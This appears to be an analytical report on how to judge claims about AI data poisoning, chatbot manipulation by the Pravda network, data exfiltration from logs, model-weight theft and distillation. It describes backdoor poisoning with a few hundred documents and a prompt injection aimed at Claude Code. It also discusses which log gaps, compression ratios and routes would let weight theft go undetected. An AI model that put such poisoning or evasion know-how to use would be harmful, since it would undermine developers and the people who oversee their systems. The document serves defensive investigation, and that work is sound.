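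Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, a share used in one of those studies, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model. The 250 that worked made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The researchers also found that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

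Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether planted pages would get through a crawler and a filter, or whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers state that they did not demonstrate a complete, successful attack. Their largest model is also small by current standards, though the results so far give no sign that larger models are safer.

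### Why feasibility is not evidence about a particular model

These numbers don't show whether the model in the paint example is safe. The run used 120 planted pages, which is between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked, but the experiment measured gibberish after a trigger, and the agency wanted ordinary-looking advice with no trigger. Nobody knows how many pages that takes, and it could be 50 or 5,000.

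The experiments provide even less evidence about a model with no known planted pages. Souly and colleagues would have obtained the same results whether or not somebody had poisoned the insurer's model, so as evidence about that model the results have a likelihood ratio of 1. They do raise the starting estimate, because they rule out the argument that a large model is too big to poison with a few hundred documents. But they raise it for every model trained on web text, so they give no reason to suspect a particular one.

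Evidence that poisoning is feasible does little to show that a particular model was poisoned. Suppose that somebody tries to poison one model in 50, that half of these attempts get into the training data, and that half of those change the model. Then one model in 200 is poisoned. If a new experiment proved that poisoned data always changes the model, the figure would rise to only one in 100. Only provenance records and testing could distinguish that model from the other 99.

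Neither team documents a deployed model that somebody poisoned. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but their search covered only one technique and two datasets, and it doesn't cover 2025 or 2026. To confirm a case publicly, a developer would have to release records that connect a planted item to a training run, along with a test of the item's effect. One of the most widely cited allegations of 2025 included neither. Companies have little incentive to release this evidence, so the absence of a published case is weak evidence that there are none.

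### Has the Pravda network poisoned chatbots?

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), their study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, concluded that the cause was gaps in the available sources rather than manipulation.

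| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 6, 2025 | Tested April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked by four users in each of two cities |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Responses that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Responses that linked to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

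Much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from how the two teams worded their questions and counted the answers. A third of NewsGuard's prompts assumed that the false claim was true, and another third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social, which he hadn't, six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a caveat. Someone with an honest question would probably have seen a rate closer to 5%, and someone trying to elicit misinformation could probably have got a rate closer to 33%.

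Neither figure measures poisoning, because neither team examined any training data. A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training, or because it found the claim in a Pravda article while searching the web for an answer. In the second case, the problem is in the retrieved data, and the model's weights may be unaffected.

Some of NewsGuard's examples point to live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. Developers take months to train and release a model, so the chatbot must have found the article through search. The audit's best evidence that chatbots learned false claims from Pravda in training is that two of the ten cited no sources and still repeated false claims. But a chatbot can search without citing what it finds, and it can get a false claim from a source other than Pravda.

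Alyukov and colleagues tested the alternative explanation, data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. They divided their questions into three groups:

- Three were on well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers linked to Pravda.
- Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of the 160 answers linked to Pravda.
- Five were on obscure details found only in Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers linked to Pravda.

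The researchers reasoned that if the training data had been successfully manipulated, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. The pattern fits live search well, since a search engine will return whatever it has when better sources are missing. But it doesn't rule out training. A model trained on thousands of reliable articles about NATO and only a few Pravda stories about a laboratory in Armenia might also give wrong answers only about the laboratory.

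Of the 21 answers in the study that supported a false claim, only four cited Pravda links as support. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. Those errors could have come from other websites, training or guesswork, although the researchers thought guesswork unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes. The study is good evidence that Pravda links appear mainly where other sources are scarce, but weaker evidence about where the false answers came from. The researchers call it preliminary.

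Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that data voids and deliberate seeding can also operate together. Somebody can fill a void on purpose, and if search then retrieves that material, the operation has succeeded without altering any training data.

### How the allegation grew

NewsGuard opened its report by accusing the Pravda network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though later passages also discuss the saturation of training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard's sentence about retrieved data in the text. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's content goes into the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard also wrote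 that 3.6 million articles were now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but its audit found links to 92 articles.

There is strong evidence that the Pravda network's articles exist, since anyone can read them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cite them as sources, and these citations are one way the articles could reach training data.

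The evidence on deliberate placement is mixed. The network's origin is fairly well documented, because Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its purpose has to be inferred. One of its English-language sites has fewer than a thousand visitors a month, which suggests the articles aren't meant for people. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told an audience there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", but NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs the network. Alyukov and colleagues also point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

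Neither audit documents inclusion in a training run or an effect on a model. Several checks could supply that evidence.

| Check | Expected result if live search is the source | Expected result if training is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions with search switched off | The false answers mostly stop | They continue |
| With search off, compare false claims from before and after the model's training data end | No difference | The model repeats only the older claims |
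| Search the training manifests and files for Pravda articles | There may be none | The articles are there |
| Train two small models, one with the articles and one without | Both give similar answers | Only the model trained on the articles repeats the claims |

Outsiders can run the first two checks on any model that works without search. Only a developer can search the manifests, and finding the articles there would show that they were included but not that they affected the model. Even a clear effect might be hard to attribute to Pravda. The network copies its material from other outlets, so a model could have learned the same claim from the original story on a state broadcaster's website.

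Results can also change quickly. In a brief retest published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). Either better search results or newer models could explain the change.

A newspaper could accurately have written in 2025: "Chatbots sometimes repeat false claims published by a pro-Russian network, and some cite its articles. Researchers suspect that the network targets AI systems. At least some of the articles reached the chatbots through live web search. The tests did not examine whether any model was trained on them."

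## What must the logs show before a report says that data were exfiltrated?

Copying data leaves the originals unchanged. The files still match their hashes and the model still behaves as before, so checks for tampering and poisoning won't reveal the theft. Investigators have to look for traces of the copying and of the transfer out of the company.

A report can say that data were exfiltrated when the evidence shows that the owner's data left the owner's environment without anyone's approval. A single log rarely establishes all of this. A file-access log usually doesn't record where the file went next, and a log of outgoing traffic doesn't record what the traffic contained.

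### From a stolen key to a stranger's hands

| Step | Where to look | What the entry contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone signs in with a credential | Identity and VPN logs | Account, time, network address | Who was using the account |
| The account lists data | Storage or database log | Folder or table, account, time | Whether anyone opened a file |
| The account reads data | Storage read log, mailbox access log | File or message, account, address that asked for it | Whether the reader kept a copy |
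| Someone exports or stages a copy | Export events, snapshot events, file logs on the machine | Dataset, account, time, sometimes the destination | Whether the copy left |
| Bytes leave the network | Flow records, firewall and proxy logs | Sender, destination, time, volume | What the bytes were |
| The data turn up elsewhere | A seller's sample, a public post, a seized server | The data themselves | When and from whom the holder got them |

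An intruder can skip steps, so a missing log entry in the middle of the sequence doesn't show that the theft stopped there. Someone who already knows the file names doesn't need to list the folder, and someone who reads email directly from a computer abroad doesn't need to stage a copy first.

### What the logs record by default

Many of these records exist only if someone turned on logging before the break-in. CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, separates management events, such as sharing a copy of a disk, from data events, such as reading a stored file. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail records data events only for the types of resource the customer has added, and this costs extra. The table also draws on IBM for Windows and on the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an investigation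 by a US panel of officials and private experts, for email.

| Record | If the customer changes nothing |
|---|---|
| AWS management events, including the creation and sharing of disk copies | On, and searchable for 90 days |
| Reads of files stored with AWS | Off |
| Reads of the contents of an AWS disk copy | Off |
| AWS network flow records | None until the customer creates a flow log |
| File access on Windows computers | Often off |
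| Reads of individual emails in Microsoft's Exchange Online | Available only with a premium licence in June 2023 |

With default AWS settings, a company could find out that an intruder shared a copy of its disk, but not that the intruder read every file in its file storage.

Customers can also log only part of their storage. One example in AWS's documentation logs only writes to a single folder. That log would help an investigator who suspects poisoning, because it would show who altered a file, but it would not show whether anyone had read or downloaded one. A company that says it logs its storage may therefore have no record that could show theft.

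Cost and storage space are the main reasons for these gaps. IBM points out that copying tens of thousands of files can generate tens of thousands of log entries. Its investigators often find out how an intruder got in and how much data left the network, but not which files it included. They rarely see detailed file logs at companies that haven't already suffered a large theft.

When a read entry exists, its network address helps show whether the data left the company. If the address belongs to a machine inside the company, the data had not yet left when the read took place. If it belongs to an outside computer, the storage service sent the file there, so the read log is also evidence of transfer. The investigator still has to find out whether the reader was an intruder or an employee working away from the office.

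Email systems keep some useful records, which Salour, Mirza and colleagues, a group of lawyers and forensic analysts, list in *Forensic Artifacts Play Legal Role in Cyber Incident Response* (2022). An intruder's search terms, such as "wire transfer", show what the intruder was looking for. Forwarding rules show whether the intruder set the mailbox to send messages to an outside address. Some of these records don't last long; at the time, Google's email search logs went back only 30 days.

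### Exports and shared copies

Many databases and online services can export their contents to a file, and the log entry for an export usually includes the account that requested it. In September 2022 an intruder at Uber downloaded the company's vulnerability reports from HackerOne, a service through which outside researchers report security flaws. Aspir (2022), in *Uber Cybersecurity Incident*, notes that HackerOne's audit log has a specific event for exporting reports, so investigators can search for every export and see who made it. An export entry is usually better evidence of copying than a long list of reads, because software routinely reads files. But an intruder who copies the same data with ordinary queries may never trigger an export event.

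A snapshot is a copy of a whole disk at one moment. On AWS, the owner can share a snapshot with another customer's account. The owner's management events show when someone created, copied or shared a snapshot, according to AWS (2021). But when another account reads a shared snapshot, AWS doesn't send the data events to the owner. The victim can therefore establish from its own logs that an outside account was able to read the whole disk, but not whether it did. The read also doesn't pass through the victim's network, so its flow records won't show unusual traffic.

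In that situation, the victim should write that someone "gave an outside account access to a full copy of the disk" and ask AWS whether it has any record of the other account's activity.

### Outgoing traffic

A flow record shows which two addresses exchanged traffic and how much, but not what they sent. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, one record can by default combine up to ten minutes of traffic between the same two addresses.

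Flow logs can miss traffic even when they are switched on. AWS's *Flow log limitations* says that the service sometimes skips records because of a capacity limit or an internal error. AWS marks the affected periods, so an investigator should check for those marks before concluding that no data left the network. Some flow logs record only a sample of traffic. SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, describes a sampling setting with a default of 50%, so some transfers may leave no record.

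Proxy and DNS logs can help identify the destination. A web proxy is a server that passes requests from a company's computers to the internet, and its log usually includes the name of the website and often the size of an upload. The log can't show the content of encrypted traffic unless the company has set up the proxy to decrypt it, and it omits traffic that took another route. DNS is the system that translates website names into network addresses. A DNS log might show that a machine looked up a file-sharing site, but that doesn't show that the machine sent anything to the site. Small amounts of data can also leave inside the lookups themselves, and AWS's flow logs don't record lookups sent to Amazon's DNS server.

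### Matching a read to a transfer

Neither a large read nor a burst of outgoing traffic is enough to show exfiltration. Backup software, search tools and training runs may read an entire data store, and an engineer who sends a new model to a customer may cause the biggest traffic spike of the month. The case becomes much stronger if the investigator can match the read to the outgoing traffic in four respects.

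- **Time.** The transfer has to follow the read, or at least overlap with it. The times in an AWS flow record can be up to 60 seconds late, and other machines' clocks may be further out, so an investigator shouldn't rely on the order of two events a few seconds apart.
- **Identity.** The storage log names an account or key, whereas the flow log names network addresses. The link between them is the machine that requested the files and then sent the traffic. If the traffic passed through a shared gateway, a record made there may show the gateway's address instead of the machine's. AWS has a separate field for the original address, but leaves it out of the default format.
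- **Destination.** An address that the company has never used before is more suspicious than its usual backup provider. Even so, intruders can rent space from the same cloud companies as everybody else.
- **Volume.** The amount sent should make sense given the amount read, allowing for compression.

### An example: 48 GB read, 1.2 GB sent

Suppose somebody steals an access key from the insurer and uses it one night in September. By then the insurer has switched on read logging for its claim files and flow logging for most of its network.

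| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10–02:41 | Storage reads | The stolen key reads 9,600 claim files, 48 GB in total, from an internal machine used for reports |
| 02:58–03:14 | Network flows | The same machine sends 1.2 GB to an outside address that nobody recognises |

The same machine read the data and made the transfer, which began 17 minutes after the last read and went to a new destination. The investigator also finds that in the previous 90 days this machine sent more than a gigabyte to an unfamiliar address on only two nights, so a coincidence is possible but unlikely.

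The volumes are harder to interpret, because the machine read 40 times as much as it sent. The investigator compresses the 9,600 files with an ordinary program and gets 12 GB, a quarter of their original size. At that rate, the 1.2 GB that the machine sent could contain about 960 files of average size, a tenth of the collection. Without compression, it could contain only about 240.

But the intruder may have taken smaller files than average. Most of the 48 GB is scanned photographs of damaged houses, and the text of each claim takes up only about 20 KB. The text of all 9,600 claims would come to 192 MB, less than a sixth of the 1.2 GB, so the intruder could have taken every customer's name, address and bank details.

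There may also have been other transfers. The insurer has no flow logs for the link between this machine and its branch offices, which have their own internet connections. Its report could say:

"On September 9 someone used a stolen key to read 48 GB of claim files from a machine inside our network. Shortly afterwards, that machine sent 1.2 GB to an outside address we do not recognise. This traffic very likely included some of the claim data, but we do not know which data or how many customers are affected. The data may have been compressed. We have no traffic logs for the machine's link to our branch offices, so more data may have left that way."

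A newspaper that reported the theft of 48 GB would be treating a read inside the network as a transfer out of it. If the insurer announced that the intruder took "only 1.2 GB", it would be assuming that its flow logs were complete. The word "only" would also make the theft sound small, when it may have included every customer's bank details.

Investigators might find the missing information on the machine itself. Intruders often pack files into an archive before sending them and delete the archive afterwards, and IBM explains that traces of it may remain in the computer's memory and on its disk. These traces can disappear if someone restarts the computer or if investigators take a week to copy the disk. Suppose they find traces of a 1.19 GB archive, created at 02:55, whose index lists 950 claim files. The time and size closely fit the transfer, which would be slightly larger than the archive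 because sending a file over a network always adds some data. The insurer could then say that the intruder almost certainly exfiltrated those 950 files, but it still couldn't say that the others were safe.

Without such traces, the insurer faces the choice Salour and colleagues describe. It can assume the intruder took everything and notify every customer, or assume the intruder took nothing and notify nobody. Warning all 9,600 customers is a sensible precaution, but the warning should say someone *may* have taken their data.

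### The theft of US government email in 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital tokens that prove who a user is, so Microsoft's email system accepted the hackers as valid users.

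The State Department detected the intruders through MailItemsAccessed, a log that records access to messages in a mailbox. The department had bought the premium licence that included the log, and its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual activity in it. The alert went off on June 16. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

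The Cyber Safety Review Board stresses that buying the log would not have been enough, because few organisations analysed its huge number of entries in detail. The State Department had spent three years learning what ordinary access to its mailboxes looked like, and its rules compared each program that opened a mailbox with the programs that normally did.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later tested the hackers' method using tokens it had generated itself. It concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. If an organisation had the log for the whole period and found no such entries, that was therefore good evidence that the hackers had not read its mail by this method.

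Few if any of the other victims had that log. Microsoft switched it on for victims it had identified, but could not supply entries for earlier weeks because it had never collected them. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion and at first reported that the hackers had accessed and exfiltrated data on June 21. Other audit logs it provided later showed access on June 6. British investigators could not verify Microsoft's claims about earlier activity and had to ask the victims what their mailboxes might have contained. The number of emails taken from British accounts remains unknown.

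The published start date may also reflect how long the logs were kept. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to May 15, about a month before the State Department raised the alarm. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based its date on logs that it normally kept for 30 days.

The State Department said at a press briefing that the hackers took about 60,000 emails from it alone. There is strong evidence that those emails were exfiltrated, because the log showed access and the US government also obtained a copy of the disk of a server the hackers had rented. The disk revealed one compromised State Department account beyond the 12 the department had already found, so even the best-prepared victim missed at least one account until it had evidence from outside its own systems.

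No known log entry records the theft of the signing key. Microsoft is confident that somebody stole it, because the hackers used it to sign tokens that Microsoft's system had not issued. Microsoft investigated 46 explanations, including that the hackers used a quantum computer to work out the key, but nothing in the review supports that one. The hackers' use of the key is good evidence that it left Microsoft, but doesn't show when or how.

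Microsoft nevertheless published an explanation in September 2023. It wrote that the key had been in a crash dump, a file of a computer's memory saved when a program fails, and that the hackers had probably taken it from there, though it admitted that it had no logs of the exfiltration. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024. The first version should have presented the crash dump explanation as a hypothesis. Customers who believed the post would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the weakness.

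By early July 2023, Microsoft had revoked the key, replaced other signing keys, and fixed the flaw that let a key for consumer accounts open government mailboxes. The Board wrote in March 2024 that Microsoft had charged extra for detailed logs "until recently". The Board recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' business data at no extra charge and keep those records for at least six months. It also recommended keeping access logs for each signing key while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. The stolen key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023, so this rule would have required Microsoft to keep the key's access logs for about nine years.

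### A seller's sample

The first sign of a data theft is sometimes an offer to sell the data. On February 6, 2025, someone using the name "emirking" claimed on BreachForums, a website where criminals trade stolen data, to have more than 20 million access codes for OpenAI accounts, and posted a sample of 30 logins.

The next day, Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025) said the seller's words suggested that the codes could bypass OpenAI's login system. TechRadar's *Hackers offer 20 million OpenAI credentials for sale* repeated a theory that someone had exploited a flaw in OpenAI's login site or obtained an administrator's password. Both theories were based on what the seller had written, not on OpenAI's logs.

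The security company KELA reports in *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) that all 30 logins in the sample were already in its collection of data taken by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from people's computers. The logins came from 14 sources. The infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024 and involved at least five kinds of malware.

This is strong evidence about where those 30 logins came from. Suppose one in 20 OpenAI accounts was already in KELA's collection. If the seller had broken into OpenAI and picked 30 accounts at random, the chance that KELA already had all of them would be (1/20)^30, which is effectively zero. The passwords were almost certainly stolen from users' own computers, not from OpenAI.

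The sample is much weaker evidence about the rest of the 20 million logins. Even if the seller had chosen the 30 logins at random, up to about 10% of the full set, or two million accounts, could have come from somewhere else without making this result surprising. But sellers can show whatever looks most convincing, or whatever they happen to have. Nobody outside the sale has shown that the 20 million logins exist. KELA itself collected a little over three million compromised OpenAI accounts in 2024.

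KELA's headline is stronger than its analysis, which concludes only that most of the logins on offer were unrelated to a breach of OpenAI. KELA sells monitoring for stolen passwords, so it benefits when people worry about infostealers, but the matches in its data are still good evidence. OpenAI was more careful. It told SecurityWeek that it had "not seen any evidence" linking the logins to a compromise of its systems "to date", but did not say which records it had checked.

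An accurate news report could have said: "A seller claims to have 20 million OpenAI logins. All 30 in the sample match passwords that malware had already taken from users' computers. The sample gives no sign of a break-in at OpenAI, and nobody has confirmed the total."

When the data in a sample do come from a company, the investigator has to find out which copy they came from. The theft can't have happened before the newest record was created. Internal account numbers that never appear in public point to the company or one of its suppliers. Companies can also plant fictitious customers in their data. If an insurer puts an invented policyholder only in the copy it gives to its printing firm, and that name turns up in a sample, the data came from the printing firm's copy. The same tests work for data found on a public website, where there may be no seller to question.

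### A supplier's export

The evidence was better in a case that OpenAI disclosed nine months later. Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites, collected data for OpenAI about visitors to the site where developers manage their accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset, and it gave OpenAI a copy of that dataset on November 25.

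OpenAI could therefore read the data itself instead of guessing from the size of a transfer. The dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations and some technical details. OpenAI's assurance that the incident exposed no chats, passwords or payment details is also better supported than most, because OpenAI could check the dataset for them and knew what it had sent to Mixpanel. This assumes that Mixpanel handed over everything the attacker had exported.

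The notice first says that readers' profile information "may have been included" in the export, then warns of phishing because names and email addresses "were included". Both wordings can be right about the same data, because the dataset contained names but a reader of a public notice couldn't know whether their own was among them. OpenAI wrote to affected users individually and didn't need to say "may" to them.

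In the notice, OpenAI at first mentioned only users of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. On December 19 it added that the export also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had notified all of them along with the API users, and that its understanding of the incident had not otherwise changed.

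Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* gives less detail about the data. It says the company reviewed its authentication, session and export logs, which are the right ones for tracing a stolen account from sign-in to export. But it doesn't say what the attacker exported, and neither company mentions a record of the file reaching an outside computer. The attacker very probably downloaded it, since there is little other reason to export a dataset from somebody else's account. Still, only the export is documented, and "exfiltrated" is a well-supported inference.

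A supplier can also use its records to dispute a claim. Soon afterwards, extortionists threatened Pornhub with data about its paying users, allegedly taken from Mixpanel. Mixpanel told Cyber Daily that it could find "no indication" that anyone had stolen the data from it, in November 2025 or at any other time. It said that a legitimate employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023.

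If that is correct, it counts against a theft in November 2025. But an intruder could have used the "legitimate" account, and the hackers who read the State Department's email also appeared to be valid users. Investigators would need the 2023 sign-in records, including the device and network address, to find out whether an employee or an intruder opened the data that year. If the extortionists' data are genuine, a copy got out, but the data don't show whether it came from Mixpanel or from Pornhub's parent company.

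## When can a report say that a model was stolen or copied?

The insurer couldn't tell how many customers' details were in the 1.2 GB that left its network. The theft of a large model is easier to rule out, because the developer knows the exact size of the weights file, and the weights are of little use to a thief who doesn't get nearly all of them.

Many public accusations of model theft aren't about a model's weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo that accuses mostly China-based groups of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation separately from industrial espionage.

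Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model and can run it without the developer, while someone who distils the model gets a new one with some of the original's skills. Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities and is not illegal, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and some sell customers the tools to do it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorized distillation from adversarial distillation.

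### Would the weights have fitted?

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

An intruder gets into the system that stores this file. The developer has complete logs of outgoing traffic for the whole time the intruder had access, and the traffic adds up to 40 GB. That is 4% of the file's size, so the whole uncompressed file did not leave by that route.

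The intruder might have compressed the file first. The 1,000 GB file would have to shrink by a factor of 25 to fit within 40 GB, which would leave about a third of a bit for each weight that used to have eight. Engineers who compress models to run them more cheaply usually shrink a file with one byte per weight by a factor of two to four, and going much further tends to damage the model's answers. But research on compression is making this limit less reliable, and a thief may accept a damaged copy.

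The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The logs cover every route out and count all the traffic, not a sample of it. They would miss a disk that somebody carried out of the building, or a snapshot shared with an outside cloud account.
- The logs go back to the first day of access. An intruder who sends 40 GB a week can move the entire uncompressed file in 25 weeks.
- The developer has the file size right. If each weight takes up two bytes, the file is 2 TB, and the intruder would have to compress it 50 times.
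- The intruder wanted this particular model. A complete model with 40 billion one-byte weights would fit into 40 GB, and so would a great many adapters.

The calculation can rule out a theft but can't establish one, because a terabyte of outgoing traffic may be routine. Developers regularly send weights to other data centres and to cloud partners. An investigator who finds a transfer that large still has to match it to a read of the weight file, as with any other data.

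### Limits on outgoing traffic

Because the weights file is large, developers can also slow a theft by capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold it, which gives the security team longer to notice. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in 2025, when it tightened its security standard for its most capable models.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send 1 TB | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 16 times |
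|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 14 hours |

A limit on outgoing traffic is also useful after a break-in if the traffic logs are missing. If an intruder had access for three hours and the limit was 100 megabits a second, at most 135 GB could have left by that route. To take the whole terabyte file that way, the intruder would have had to compress it to less than a seventh of its size. The investigator has to check that the limit was on at the time and that nobody had raised it. Outsiders can repeat the calculation only if the developer publishes the limit, which it may prefer to keep from attackers.

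### When a copy turns up

The best evidence of theft is a copy of the model's weights file in somebody else's hands. An exact copy has the same hash as the original. A fine-tuned or compressed copy doesn't, but most of its weights will still be close to the originals. A distilled model normally has quite different weights, because its developer started from other weights and trained only on the original model's answers. Comparing the two files can therefore distinguish theft from distillation, unless the thief has disguised the copy. Two models can also have similar weights because both developers started from the same public model, so a report needs to exclude that explanation before claiming theft.

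Several Chinese developers publish their weights. An American developer that suspects one of them can make this comparison with its own weights, but nobody else can while those weights are secret.

### Grading the evidence of distillation

A rival that trains on a model's answers requests them through accounts on the service the developer sells, so a log of outgoing traffic contains nothing unusual. The developer can study the accounts and their requests but can't observe the training, which happens on the rival's computers.

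| Evidence | Innocent explanation | That someone collected answers for training | That a particular rival trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | They all belong to one reseller | Moderate | Weak |
| Query patterns | Somebody is testing the model, or running one template over many documents | Moderate to strong | Weak |
| Volume | A popular app uses the model | Weak | Weak |
| A rival's staff identified from request data | Engineers use the model for everyday coding | Moderate | Moderate |
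| Similar style | Both models learned from chatbot text on the open web | Weak | Weak |
| A model that calls itself by another's name | The same web text, or an instruction in the prompt | Weak | Weak |
| The rival's own papers or training records | Few | Strong | Strong, for the model they describe |

Resellers make linked accounts hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Two accounts with the same payment card may therefore be used by unrelated customers of the same reseller.

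Query patterns are more informative. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek gave Claude completed answers and asked it to write the reasoning that might have led to them. In bulk, such requests are useful for training a reasoning model and have few other uses.

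The number of requests is a poor guide to whether someone is copying a model. A company with a busy app can send millions without copying anything, while a developer that wants to use the answers to improve an existing model may need very few. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Chinese model with 72 billion weights.

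A model calling itself ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of distillation, though readers tend to find it the most persuasive kind. The web is full of chatbot conversations that any developer may have collected by accident. If 90% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and 60% of other recent models do too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which raises a 30% probability of distillation to 39%. A similar writing style is weak evidence for the same reason. A model that never uses the other model's name may still have been distilled, because a careful developer can delete the name from the answers before training. A prompt can also change what a model calls itself. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax used prompt injections to try to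 trick Anthropic's Claude Code into taking itself for a MiniMax product.

A provider could get better evidence by giving suspected accounts a dozen answers that contain harmless invented details. If the rival's next model repeated several of those details, coincidence would be very unlikely. Before claiming that the rival had copied its model, the provider would have to check that nobody had posted those answers online.

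### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. By February 2026 it had told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways", according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. Computer Weekly quotes its warning to lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. A provider's traffic logs can't show who wrote a program or why, so the claim about employees must rest on either a source inside DeepSeek or an inference from the traffic.

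On February 23, 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers at the company |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
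| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its published product plans |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these identifications, in some cases because other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. The company doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so if the identifications are right, the accounts broke its rules no matter what the users wanted the answers for.

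The evidence that the companies trained on the answers is less direct. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That fits distillation well, but many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on its first day. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary use, since the US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development.

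Anthropic went further when it wrote that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its post contains no test of that claim, such as a comparison between models trained with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but the post describes the evidence without including logs or account records, so outsiders can't check the figures. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and argues in the same post that its findings support export controls on chips, which it has long favoured. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they make it more important for outsiders to see the records.

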